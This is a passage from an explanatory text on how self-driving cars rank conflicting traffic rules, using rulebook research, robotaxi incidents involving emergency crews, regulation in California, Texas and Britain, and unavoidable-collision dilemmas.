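Because the car will sometimes break a rule, the score has to distinguish bad violations from slight ones. Censi and colleagues give three ways to score a speed limit of 45 km/h. The simplest is 1 for any speeding and 0 for none. The second counts the time spent over the limit, and the third multiplies that time by the largest excess. Here are the scores for three invented drives:

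| Drive | Yes or no | Seconds over the limit | Seconds × largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h for 4 seconds | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| 90 km/h for 2 seconds | 1 | 2 | 90 |
| 60 km/h for 30 seconds | 1 | 30 | 450 |

Under the yes-or-no score, a car that has to speed at all does no better by slowing down again. A score that counts only time ranks two seconds at 90 km/h above four seconds at 50. The third score ranks them as most people probably would. In effect, a graded score includes a contrary-to-duty obligation: a car that must speed should do so briefly and by as little as possible.

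The choice matters more for collisions. Suppose a car cannot avoid hitting a pedestrian but can brake from 50 km/h to 25 km/h first. A yes-or-no ban on collisions gives both options a score of 1, so the lower rules decide. If one of them penalises hard braking as uncomfortable, the car will hit the pedestrian at 50 km/h. Censi and colleagues instead score the kinetic energy that the collision transfers to human bodies. The car then brakes, because kinetic energy depends on the square of speed and halving the car's speed cuts its energy to a quarter.

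### A double line and four ways past an obstacle

In the first example, an obstacle blocks the lane and the car is going too fast to stop. It can stay in its lane and crash, or swerve across a double solid line into an empty lane. Swerving breaks the rule against crossing the line, but the rule against collisions ranks higher, so the car swerves, and crossing the line is justified. But if the car had been driving too fast for the distance it could see, its designers could have avoided the conflict by making it slow down earlier.

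Another example has four trajectories. Trajectory *a* ends at an obstacle. Trajectory *b* squeezes past it without leaving the lane, *c* crosses the lane boundary to leave more room, and *d* does the same by a longer route.

| Trajectory | Blocked | Crosses lane boundary | Too close to obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| *b* | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second shortest |
| *c* | 0 | 1 | 0 | Second longest |
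| *d* | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

The rule against getting blocked has the highest priority, and the preference for short routes has the lowest. In between are lane keeping and clearance, the rule about distance from obstacles, and the rulebook does not rank these two against each other. The comparisons go as follows:

- *b* beats *a*. It is longer, but it does better on the more important rule about getting blocked.
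- *c* beats *d*, because they differ only in length.
- *d* beats *a*. It crosses the lane boundary, but it is not blocked.
- *b* and *c* are incomparable. *b* does worse on clearance and *c* does worse on lane keeping, and neither makes up for it on a more important rule.

The rulebook therefore rules out *a* and *d* but leaves the car free to take *b* or *c*. A developer can settle the matter by adding one priority:

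| Added priority | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| Lane keeping above clearance | *b*, *c*, *d*, *a* |
| Clearance above lane keeping | *c*, *d*, *b*, *a* |

Both orders preserve every ranking in the original rulebook. When Censi and colleagues gave the two versions to the planner of their research car, the car stayed in its lane while passing a stationary vehicle under the first order and crossed the lane boundary under the second.

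### Should a car prefer the crash that is not its fault?

Suppose that in the double-line example a car is oncoming, so swerving would also end in a collision. Censi and colleagues split the collision rule in two. The higher-ranked rule covers collisions that would be the self-driving car's fault, and the lower-ranked rule covers collisions that somebody else causes. The self-driving car then stays in its lane and hits the obstacle.

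They tested this by making the planner believe that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving towards the car at 1 metre per second. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could brake by at most 3.5 metres per second squared. Stopping would take

9.5² / (2 × 3.5) ≈ 12.9 metres

so it could not avoid a crash. The violation score was the car's expected speed at impact. With a single rule for all collisions, the car swerved into the other lane, because the longer path gave it more room to brake. With the at-fault rule on top, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving on the wrong side of the road. By the planner's own measure, the second rulebook chose the harder crash.

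Moral reasons support this choice. The driver in the other lane has done nothing wrong and relies on others to stay on their own side. Swerving would shift the danger from someone who helped to create it to someone who did not. W. D. Ross might have seen the swerve as a breach of the duty not to injure others. Road users can also predict a car more easily if it does not swerve into their path.

But these reasons do not support a strict priority, under which even the slightest collision that is the car's fault counts as worse than a deadly one that is not. A pedestrian who runs into the road may be legally at fault. If the car could avoid him only by scraping an oncoming car, the two collision rules alone would make it hit him. Censi and colleagues put human safety at the top of their fuller example of a rulebook, which would save the pedestrian. But if the safety rule also scored harm by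 degree, fault would matter only when two crashes were exactly equally harmful.

One way to separate ethics from liability management is to ask whether the manufacturer would still want the rule if it had to pay the same compensation for either crash. If the crashes were similarly severe, the manufacturer might still want to protect an innocent driver. It would have much more trouble explaining why it preferred a serious injury to a dented door. A defensible rulebook would therefore rank crashes first by expected harm to people, treat small differences in harm as ties, and break those ties by fault. It would also have to comply with the law on choosing between victims, which varies between countries.

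In this test, however, harder braking would have removed the conflict. Most cars can brake about twice as hard as the test car did on a dry road, and at 7 metres per second squared it would have stopped in less than 7 metres. Censi and colleagues limited the braking to force a collision, but a real car that braked so gently in an emergency would have a design fault, whichever vehicle it hit.

### From a ranking to a driving plan

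A rulebook can compare trajectories, but the car still has to find a good one. Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, did this for a realistic model of a car with eight rules. They required every two rules to be either ranked or equal, so that no trajectories were incomparable. Their method relaxes the rules from the bottom up:

1. It looks for a trajectory that keeps every rule.
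2. If there is none, it lets the car break the rules in the lowest group, but as little as possible.
3. If that fails, it relaxes the next group instead, then both groups together, and so on up the ranking.

Each rule has its own formula for the violation score. The minimum-speed formula squares the shortfall at each moment, averages the squares over the trip and takes the square root. If the slowest possible speed is zero, stopping for a quarter of the trip scores 0.5, the same as driving the whole way at half the minimum speed. The pedestrian score also uses squares, so coming a metre too close to one pedestrian counts the same as coming half a metre too close to each of four. Although the ranking puts pedestrians first, the formula determines how the car weighs one pedestrian's safety against another's.

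The same method can check a trajectory after the fact, failing it if the program can find a better one. In one test, a hand-drawn route past a parked car scored 0.025 for leaving the lane and 0.01 for coming too close to a moving vehicle. The program found an alternative that kept its distance from the vehicle but scored 0.028 for leaving the lane and 0.742 for driving too slowly. The hand-drawn route failed because even a tiny breach of the clearance rule outweighs any breach of the lower-ranked rules on lane keeping and speed. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the check may fail too many trajectories, since a slightly better alternative is enough to fail one, and they suggest adding a "provisional pass".

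Obeying the ranking also produced unwanted behaviour. In the same scene, the planner's first solution was to stop behind the parked car and stay there. This broke only the minimum speed rule, which had the lowest priority, whereas passing would have meant leaving the lane. The rulebook had no rule requiring the car to reach its destination, so Xiao and colleagues suggest adding a "reach goal" rule that outranks lane keeping.

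Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, made planning with ranked rules fast enough for real-time use. Checking every combination of six rules could take 64 searches, but their planner needs only two. It rewards the car for each rule the car obeys, and each reward is slightly more than double the reward for the next rule down the ranking. With three rules, the rewards are about 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01, so obeying the top rule alone earns more than obeying the other two together. In six simulated situations, the planner never took longer than 0.133 seconds to make a plan.

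Their six rules for ordinary roads, from most to least important, are:

1. Do not collide.
2. Do not cross a solid line.
3. Do not cross a dashed line.
4. End up pointing along the lane.
5. Drive at 2 metres per second or more.
6. Drive at 15 metres per second or less.

When the car was going too fast to stop for a stationary vehicle, it changed lanes, or used the hard shoulder if another car was in the way. When it was slow enough to stop, it stopped, because the rules about lines outrank the minimum speed. Oddly, this means that a car that is going too fast gets past the obstacle, while a more careful one waits behind it even if the next lane is empty.

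The method runs faster because it gives up graded scores. The rewards depend on whether the car keeps each rule, and the degree of violation only breaks ties. None of the six situations involved an unavoidable collision, but in such a collision the ranking could make the planner prefer a faster crash. A car that hits someone at 10 metres per second breaks only the first rule, while a car that brakes to 1 metre per second before the impact also breaks the minimum speed rule. A manufacturer that used this method would need a separate graded rule for the severity of collisions.

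Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, combine a strict ranking with graded scores. Their program rounds each violation score to one of a fixed number of steps and joins the results into a single number, with the most important rule first. If the steps run from 0 to 9, a trajectory that scores 0 for collisions, 4 for lane keeping and 7 for progress becomes 047, and one that scores 1, 0 and 0 becomes 100. An ordinary solver can then look for the smallest number. Differences smaller than one step disappear, so whoever chooses the steps also decides which violations are too small to matter.

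In their example, a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane. The trajectory that hits something ranks worst. The one that makes the most progress never returns to its lane, so it ranks below one that goes round the vehicle and then moves back. Wording the rule as "return to your lane" instead of "never leave your lane" lets the car pass the vehicle.

### Violations that come from not looking far enough ahead

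In the examples so far, the conflict already exists when the planner starts work. Sometimes the planner causes it. Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, a longer version of their earlier paper, compared a car that could sense only 20 metres around it with one that knew everything about the scene in advance. Both had to slow down for parked cars and pedestrians, and these were their scores for breaking the minimum speed rule:

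| Scene | Car that senses 20 metres | Car with full information |
|---|---|---|
| One parked car | 0.6219 | 0.4410 |
| Two parked cars | 0.7221 | 0.5280 |
| Parked car, with someone getting out | 0.6034 | 0.3594 |

The car with limited sensing did between 37% and 68% worse. The gap might have been larger, because at first this car did not pass any parked cars. The team had to move the parked cars slightly in two of the scenes and relax the lane rule in the third.

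Limited foresight can cause serious violations as well as minor ones, such as driving too slowly. A car that can see 20 metres ahead and brakes at 3.5 metres per second squared can stop for a stationary obstacle only if it is travelling below about 43 km/h. If it drives faster, it may have to choose between crashing and crossing a double line, a choice that a slower car would not face.

*Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Mair and colleagues, 2025) studies a planner that looks two seconds ahead. Such a planner cannot react to a violation that will happen in 2.1 seconds, and by the time it can, avoiding the violation may be impossible. In the paper's example, a car overtaking a long truck on a German motorway approaches a no-overtaking sign. Under the paper's version of the rule, the car must be in the right-hand lane when it reaches the sign. While the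 sign is more than two seconds away, every plan looks legal. When the sign comes within range, the truck is still alongside and the car can no longer move over in time.

Their solution keeps the short-range planner but adds a neural network that estimates how well the car will comply with traffic rules later. The network learned by trial and error in 100 scenes from drone recordings of German motorways, to which the researchers had added no-overtaking signs. Without the network, the planner started to avoid the left lane about 50 metres before a sign. The network's estimates began to fall about 70 metres before a sign. The drop began earlier in the left lane than in the right, which makes sense because a car on the left needs more time to move over.

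Huang and colleagues provide modest evidence. They report the network's progress in training and maps of its estimates, but not how many violations it prevented. They rank safe distance above the no-overtaking sign, and the sign above a rule against driving faster than traffic to the left. But they trained the network on one rule at a time and let the user choose the weights for combining the estimates, so they did not test the ranking in a conflict between rules.

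An extra 20 metres would also not be enough for many overtaking manoeuvres. Suppose a car at 25 metres per second is passing a truck at 22 and must gain another 20 metres before moving over. This takes 6.7 seconds, during which the car travels 167 metres, farther than even the 100-metre sensor range in the study. A digital map that includes the signs would be a simpler remedy, since most signs stay in place for years.

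A car's log can be misleading in such cases, because it would show that every available option broke a rule and that the car chose the least bad one. That may be true of the last two seconds, but it does not justify the violation if a planner that looked further ahead would have avoided it. An investigator should therefore also examine the car's earlier choices. The pass/fail check can help, because it searches for a better trajectory from the start of the scene with full information.

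### Ranking rules when outcomes are uncertain

A self-driving car can never predict exactly what other drivers will do. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) introduced *risk-aware rulebooks*, which give each rule a way of measuring risk and a threshold for acceptable risk. Wongpiromsarn, who helped design the original rulebook, developed a method for planning with them in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026).

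Let q(π) be the risk that a driving policy π breaks a rule, measured in the way chosen for that rule, and let γ be the threshold. The planner compares the excess risk,

e(π) = max(q(π) − γ, 0)

All policies below the threshold count as equally good on that rule, so the choice between them depends on the next rule. As with the aircraft, this keeps a tiny difference in collision risk from overriding everything else.

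The measure of risk can change the decision. Suppose a car can merge onto a motorway in two ways. The first always makes the driver behind brake gently, by 1 metre per second squared. The second usually causes no braking but forces the driver to brake by 8 in two cases out of a hundred. The table compares the average with the average of the worst 5% of cases, a measure called conditional value at risk:

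| Way of merging | Average braking | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle braking every time | 1 | 1 |
| Hard braking in 2% of cases | 0.16 | 3.2 |

A planner that minimises the average would choose the second way. If the planner uses the worst 5% and a threshold of 2, only the first way is acceptable. Wongpiromsarn applied the second measure to a simulated motorway merge with rules on collisions, braking by the driver behind, distance between vehicles and comfort. The method can be stopped at any time and gives a bound on how far its answer could be from the best one, which is useful in a car that cannot wait for the best answer.

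### Who should set the ranking

Censi and colleagues think that national or global regulations, rather than engineers, should set the most important priorities, those that concern safety and liability, after an informed public debate. They regard human safety as the clear first priority and the order of the other groups as open to discussion. Manufacturers could then decide the rest. This division makes particular sense for the at-fault rule, because a manufacturer has a financial interest in preferring crashes for which it does not have to pay.

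The mathematics allows for such a division. Censi and colleagues prove that a developer can do three things to a rulebook without reversing any strict preference it already contains:

- rank two rules that were unranked;
- merge rules of equal rank into one, for instance by adding up their scores with weights;
- add a new rule below all the others.

Adding a rule higher up could overturn earlier decisions. A regulator could therefore publish a short list of ranked rules and let manufacturers make only these three changes. Wongpiromsarn notes that any partial ranking can be completed in a similar way, and that the best policy under the complete ranking is also one of the best under the original.

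Censi and colleagues say that a partial ranking leaves manufacturers free to decide details "that we do not care about", but people may care about some of those details. If the obstacle in the four-trajectory example is a parked car whose driver is about to open the door, squeezing past endangers that driver, while crossing the lane boundary endangers oncoming traffic. Before leaving two rules unranked, a regulator should look at examples of pairs of trajectories that become incomparable and check that either trajectory would be acceptable.

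A ranking also settles little if manufacturers choose the scores and thresholds. A rule to keep clear of cyclists is less strict if the required distance is half a metre rather than two metres. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026), for example, lists 25 rules with their thresholds. Coming within about 63 centimetres of a pedestrian or cyclist breaks one of them, and getting too close to a bicycle lane breaks another with the same priority. Some rules measure only how closely the car follows a recorded driver's route, which is neither a legal nor a safety requirement.

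Censi and colleagues suggest learning some thresholds, such as the distance from obstacles, from local driving data. They argue that this is safe as long as the safety rules stay at the top of the ranking. Learned thresholds would help a car fit in with local habits, but where drivers often pass cyclists too closely, the car would learn to do the same. Regulators should therefore set minimum distances from people and let manufacturers use driving data for things like how smoothly to change lanes.

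They should also add contrary-to-duty obligations. Neither the eight rules of Xiao and colleagues nor those of Veer and colleagues require a car to stop after a crash, call for help or report what happened.

Finally, the right ranking can depend on the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of test scenes for self-driving cars, sorts rules into groups such as safety, road compliance and passenger comfort, and allows the priorities of these groups to change with the context. For an ambulance on duty, for example, progress may rank above road compliance, so that it may drive against the flow of traffic. A regulator that publishes a ranking therefore also has to specify when the ranking changes and how a car can detect the change.

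## Robotaxis that stop for safety and block emergency crews

A driverless car that is unsure what to do normally stops. Engineers call this reaching a minimal risk condition, because a stationary car is unlikely to hit anyone. But if the stopped car blocks an ambulance, it breaks the norm of letting emergency vehicles through by following the norm against endangering people nearby.

Robotaxis, or driverless taxis, now regularly cause this problem in American cities. Most of the documented cases involve Waymo, a sister company of Google with a fleet of about 4,000 cars. Not all of these cases are conflicts of norms. One test is whether a driver who understood the scene could have obeyed every norm. If so, the car misread the situation or could not act on what it detected, and the remedy is better engineering. Otherwise, the norms conflicted, and somebody has to decide which one takes priority.

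### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went out. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but that a car may first ask for confirmation that it has made the safest choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

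Suppose, for illustration, that remote staff can answer ten requests a minute and normally receive five. If an outage raises the number received to 14, the queue grows by four a minute. After half an hour, 120 requests are waiting, and a new request takes 12 minutes to reach staff. Stopping to request help is a sensible policy for one car, but it fails when hundreds of cars need help with the same problem at once.

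Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reported that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more. In a regulatory filing, SFMTA, the city's transport agency, counted three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response, but said city records were incomplete. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one call was on hold for 53 minutes.

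A driver who knew the four-way rule could have crossed these junctions legally, as Waymo's own cars did thousands of times. But a car that could not establish that crossing was safe faced a real conflict, because it ought not to enter the junction and ought not to block the road. While nobody answered its request for confirmation, it could not meet both obligations. With foresight, Waymo could have avoided this by hiring more staff, requiring fewer confirmations, or having such cars pull over to the kerb before requesting confirmation. Pulling over does not always work in a jam. In an analysis, Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so somebody might have had to free them in a particular order.

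More staff would not guarantee correct answers either. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, illegally passed a school bus because a remote worker had wrongly told it that it could, according to a preliminary federal report described by The Texas Tribune (2026).

### A blocked ambulance in Austin

Austin's emergency services received the first call about a mass shooting at 1:58 a.m. on 1 March 2026. Their commanders later told the city council that a Waymo car stopped in the middle of Nueces Street about eight minutes after the call and blocked an ambulance, which had to take another route, the Austin Chronicle reports. The car had been attempting a U-turn and was sideways across the road, according to Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026). Natario's *Video shows Waymo robo-taxi stopped in the road blocking first responders* (2026) reports that it was in the way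 for more than a minute. A police officer drove it into a nearby car park within a minute and a half of reaching the scene. City officials said that the blockage did not affect patients' care.

Waymo gave the city a detailed account of the night but kept it confidential, so the public does not know what the car detected. If people were running across its path, moving would have endangered them, while staying put blocked the ambulance. That would be a true conflict for as long as they were there. But the officer quickly found a way out, so a driver who understood the scene could probably have finished the turn or pulled in. The car probably either did not recognise the emergency or had no plan for it.

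Minutes later, four or five Waymo cars caused a second blockage at a junction in a corridor that firefighters had set up for ambulances. Ambulances queued behind the cars. Police and firefighters tried for several minutes to wave the cars on, but the cars moved only after the crews contacted Waymo's remote staff.

Texas requires drivers to obey a traffic light unless a police officer directs otherwise, so the officer's gesture is a defeater for the red light, and the cars faced no legal conflict even though the two instructions seemed incompatible. A police lieutenant told the council that driverless cars follow signals more reliably than officers' directions, and that his department had noticed this since July 2023. But obedience to the light cannot fully explain why the cars stood there, because the light went through its cycle several times. The cars apparently could not interpret a person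 waving in the road, which is a failure of recognition.

A mistake of this kind can also lead to a true conflict. In October 2025, a Waymo car entered a fire scene in Austin and reversed over a hose, which firefighters then filled with pressurised water. The car would now obstruct the firefighters if it stayed and might damage their hose if it moved. It would have avoided this conflict if it had recognised the fire scene.

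### The patrol cars on Interstate 280

On 6 November 2026, the California Highway Patrol held back traffic on a freeway near San Francisco so that officers could clear debris, a routine manoeuvre known as a traffic break. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that a Waymo car reached the front of the queue, edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars and paused. Officers drove into the gap to block it, and the car returned to its lane. The Highway Patrol said that it had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident.

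The car could have obeyed every traffic rule by staying where it was. Its passengers would have arrived a little later, but no one had a duty to take them through a police blockade. The violation was therefore avoidable until the car entered the gap, and the case did not involve a conflict of norms.

The hesitation has two possible explanations, which call for different fixes. The software may have misclassified the patrol cars as slow traffic, or it may have identified them correctly but still given more weight to making progress. The second would be a ranking error of the kind that rulebooks are meant to prevent. Determining which explanation is right would require the car's log.

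The error on the freeway was the reverse of the one in Austin, where cars stayed put when officers wanted them to go. Waymo therefore cannot fix both errors by making its cars more or less cautious in general. The cars have to work out what the officers want, because a rule such as "never pass a police car with its lights on" would have worked on the freeway but would leave a robotaxi stuck behind every officer who had pulled over to write a ticket.

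### What regulators have demanded

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) treats these events mainly as failures of recognition. In a letter to developers on 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases. It told developers to focus on the problem immediately and said it would schedule meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions. It imposed no penalty in the letter but warned that it would use its enforcement powers against developers that left significant safety problems unsolved.

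States have gone further. Texas has barred its cities from regulating driverless cars since 2017 and now requires companies to get state authorisation. The California DMV announced new rules in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). California also passed SB 1246, which SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) summarises.

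| Rules | In force | Main duties towards emergency crews | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas authorisation | End of May 2026 | Certify that cars can comply with traffic law; give the state a plan for how crews should handle them | The state can suspend or revoke authorisation |
| California regulations | From 1 July 2026 | Answer crews' calls within 30 seconds; start clearing cars from an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order | Notices of noncompliance; limits on fleet size, places, speeds and weather |
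| California SB 1246 | July 2028 | Let officials have cars moved or shut down remotely; send a local technician on request | Up to $10,000 per car that blocks crews for more than 30 minutes after they request a technician; up to $5,000 for other violations |

The emergency zones could prevent many blockages, but only if officials draw them in time. In Austin, the ambulance met the Waymo car about eight minutes after the first call. To clear the street by then with a two-minute deadline, officials would have had to issue the order within six minutes of that call. Austin already expected companies to keep cars about 1,000 feet away from major emergencies, but the zone that night was late and much smaller. An order to leave can also create a conflict if fire engines have blocked the only way out. The car should then pull over as far as it can and report that it is stuck.

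The largest fine applies only to long blockages. It would not have applied to the car on Nueces Street, which an officer moved within minutes. *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the office of Senator Dave Cortese, who wrote the law, describes a closer case. In August 2025, a driverless car was stranded near a grass fire outside Redwood City, and a highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get in and move it. Even in that case, the law's 30 minutes would start only when officials asked for a technician. A five-minute delay can kill a patient whose heart has stopped, so the fine does more to punish companies for abandoning their cars than for short stops that can be deadly.

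Other parts of the law are more useful. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), companies must have enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions they may need at once, which addresses the backlog in San Francisco. If a commercial car has no manual controls, remote staff must be able to move it as an official directs, switch it off, or put it into neutral so that crews can push it aside. These are contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply once a car is already in the way. The California Senate Judiciary Committee recorded that driverless-car companies opposed the bill.

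The department also barred Waymo from California's freeways on 11 November 2026, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that the department cited the attempt to pass the traffic break and a second incident in which three Waymo cars entered an active construction zone on Highway 101. The main reason was that cars kept entering such zones. Waymo had recalled about 4,000 cars earlier in the year after 13 similar incidents, as Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports. To return to the freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can detect construction zones and emergency vehicles and respond safely. The ban therefore addresses cars that failed to recognize these situations and a repair that did not work, rather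 than a hard choice between norms.

Waymo replied that neither incident caused a collision or an injury. It also restricted freeway driving in its other cities while it evaluated its performance, and said it was working with officials to resume.

### The safety record

The companies' best argument is that their cars crash less. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had. The difference is large, though the analysis is Waymo's own. Travis County, which includes most of Austin, had 15,872 crashes in 2024, and the city recorded only two involving a self-driving car. These local counts are weak support for the companies' argument, because there were also far fewer self-driving cars than ordinary ones.

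Crash statistics leave out cars that delay an ambulance without hitting anything. Austin keeps a separate list of incidents with driverless cars, which had reached 248 since 2023 and includes stalled cars and cars that ignored police. The city does not verify these reports, and nobody has a comparable list for human drivers, who also block ambulances. Nobody can therefore calculate whether robotaxis delay emergency crews more often per mile than other cars.

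The crash figures are a good reason to keep robotaxis on the road, but they do not justify blocking an ambulance, because the cars in Austin did not have to ignore a police officer's hand signals to avoid crashes.

### Should a car ever break traffic law?

Better recognition would remove most of these blockages, but it would not help a car in a narrow street that can make room for an ambulance behind it only by driving onto the pavement. In England and Wales, the Highway Act of 1835 makes it an offence to drive on the pavement. The Highway Code asks drivers to let emergency vehicles pass, but also to avoid mounting the kerb. A human driver might mount the kerb anyway and trust that no police officer would object.

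In November 2018, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, asked the public how a self-driving car should handle such cases. Their joint consultation paper put three main questions:

- Should a car be able to mount the pavement to avoid a collision, let an emergency vehicle pass or keep traffic flowing, or would it be acceptable to program it never to do so?
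- Should a car ever exceed the speed limit within the tolerances that the police currently accept?
- Should a car ever edge through pedestrians, so that someone who does not move faces some chance of injury?

The Commissions published an analysis of the answers in 2019, which showed no consensus. More people accepted that a car might use the pavement for emergencies than for traffic flow. Others worried about pedestrians, particularly disabled people, who need to rely on pavements being free of cars. Some respondents thought a car might need to speed to keep up with traffic or finish overtaking, while others saw no reason to build speeding into a machine. People worried about cars edging forward because this works by threatening pedestrians, but a car that never did it might be unable to move through a crowd.

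The case for letting the car drive onto the pavement seems the strongest. Doing so may save a life, and the car can check for people and move at walking pace. The rule could allow this only when an emergency vehicle has no other way past and the pavement is clearly empty, and only for as long as necessary. Sometimes the car could avoid the violation by driving ahead of the emergency vehicle to the next side road.

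The case for speeding is weaker. Police guidance generally suggests prosecuting from 10% plus 2 mph over the limit, which is 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. This tolerance allows for inaccurate speedometers and human lapses. Self-driving cars can measure and hold their speed precisely, so for them the tolerance would become a new limit of 35 mph. At that speed a car has about 36% more kinetic energy than at 30 mph. A rule could still allow a brief burst of speed to escape a collision without allowing routine speeding.

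A car can also creep through a crowd without threatening anyone. At 1 metre per second, with braking of 3 metres per second squared, it stops within

1² / (2 × 3) ≈ 0.17 metres

plus the distance it covers while reacting, perhaps another 0.2 metres. It could therefore move slowly towards a group of people and still stop half a metre short of anyone who stayed put. Some people would exploit this and stand in its way for fun. That is a nuisance for passengers, but not a reason to risk someone's foot.

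A disagreement about whether the law should state its exceptions underlies all three questions. For human drivers, the law mostly leaves exceptions to the discretion of police and courts, who judge each case afterwards. This works less well for software, because an engineer has to decide in advance when a car may mount a kerb, and that decision applies to thousands of cars. If the law states no exceptions, the company either makes that decision alone or follows the rule literally and leaves the ambulance waiting. The objection to written exceptions is that companies may stretch them, especially one as vague as "to enable traffic flow". That is a reason to write them narrowly and to collect data on how often cars use them.

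The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which followed the Commissions' final report, contains no such list. To be authorised, a car must be able to drive itself "safely and legally". The Act counts a car as driving legally if the risk that it will commit a traffic infraction is acceptably low. Ministers must also issue a statement of safety principles that aims for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In June 2025 the government began collecting evidence on what the principles should include, and it set a target of putting the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

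The standard of careful and competent driving helps with the narrow street, because a driver who met it would probably make room for the ambulance. But it does not specify how empty the pavement must be before the car can drive onto it. The safety principles, or guidance under them, could clarify this with worked examples, much as Dennis and Fisher suggested testing a robot's ethical rules on scenarios with a known right answer.

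### Who answers when there is no driver

A human driver who breaks a traffic rule for a good reason can explain the decision to a police officer or a court. A robotaxi passenger doesn't make that decision, so the duty to explain it has to fall on a company.

In California, the police can now send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car commits a moving violation. The company must report it to the state within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer asks for a priority review (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*). According to *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* (FOX 11 Los Angeles), the rules set no specific fine for companies that collect many notices, although the state can restrict their operations.

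That may work better than small fines. Maxwell also reports that Waymo received about 8,300 parking tickets in San Francisco between January 2025 and July 2026, totaling $957,008, or roughly $115 each. A large company can treat such fines as a running cost and go on parking illegally. Instead of just paying, a company with a real justification can more usefully show the regulator the car's log, explain which norm it put first and say whether it would want every car to do the same. If the regulator disagrees, the company has to change the software.

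The British Act divides responsibility between two kinds of company. The authorised self-driving entity is responsible for ensuring that the car still meets the standard for driving itself. A licensed operator is responsible for running journeys on which nobody in the car is in charge. Regulators can fine either company or order it to correct a fault or provide redress. A person in the car who could take over is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives while it drives itself. Managers can face criminal charges if their company hides or falsifies safety information, but no individual is prosecuted merely because the car crossed a white line.

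This arrangement can accommodate a justified violation. If a car mounts an empty pavement to let an ambulance through, the regulator can record an infraction, accept the reason and take no further action. Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer must still pay for injuries and property damage if the car causes an accident while driving itself, and the victim does not need to prove that anyone was at fault. The owner of a garden wall that the car knocked down would therefore be compensated, even if the car had been right to make way.

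## Collisions that cannot be avoided: who may be put at risk

Some collisions leave a self-driving car with a choice between endangering one person and endangering another. In an example from Scheutz, a boy runs into a busy street after his ball, and the car detects him and calculates that braking alone will not prevent a collision. It can stay in its lane and probably kill the boy, or swerve into a parked car and probably kill the person sitting in it.

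The norm against killing people conflicts with itself here, as Sophie's duty to protect her children did. The car violates it by killing the boy if it stays in its lane, or the person in the parked car if it swerves. Doing nothing would not avoid the violation, because the car would keep moving and hit the boy at full speed. Scheutz notes that a human driver would also be thinking of their own survival, so how people drive is an imperfect guide to what the car should do.

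A slower car might not have faced the conflict. Suppose the boy appears 10 metres ahead and the car can brake at 7 metres per second squared. Ignoring reaction time, a car travelling at 30 km/h stops within 5 metres. At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) it needs almost 14 metres, so it reaches the boy at

√(13.9² − 2 × 7 × 10) ≈ 7.3 metres per second

or about 26 km/h. That could still injure him badly, but it is much less likely to kill him than a collision at 50 km/h. Braking is worthwhile even when it cannot prevent the collision, and it makes the choice less stark than Scheutz's description suggests.

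### The German rules

In 2016, Germany's transport minister appointed 14 people to draw up ethical rules for automated driving. A former constitutional judge, Udo Di Fabio, chaired the group, which included lawyers, engineers, a Catholic bishop and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published 20 rules, four of which bear on unavoidable collisions:

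- Rule 5: Manufacturers must design cars so that dilemmas do not arise in the first place, for instance through better brakes, defensive driving or limits on where the cars may go.
- Rule 7: If harm is unavoidable, the car must put human life first and accept damage to animals or property.
- Rule 8: Nobody can write a standard answer to a choice between one human life and another, because the answer depends on the situation.
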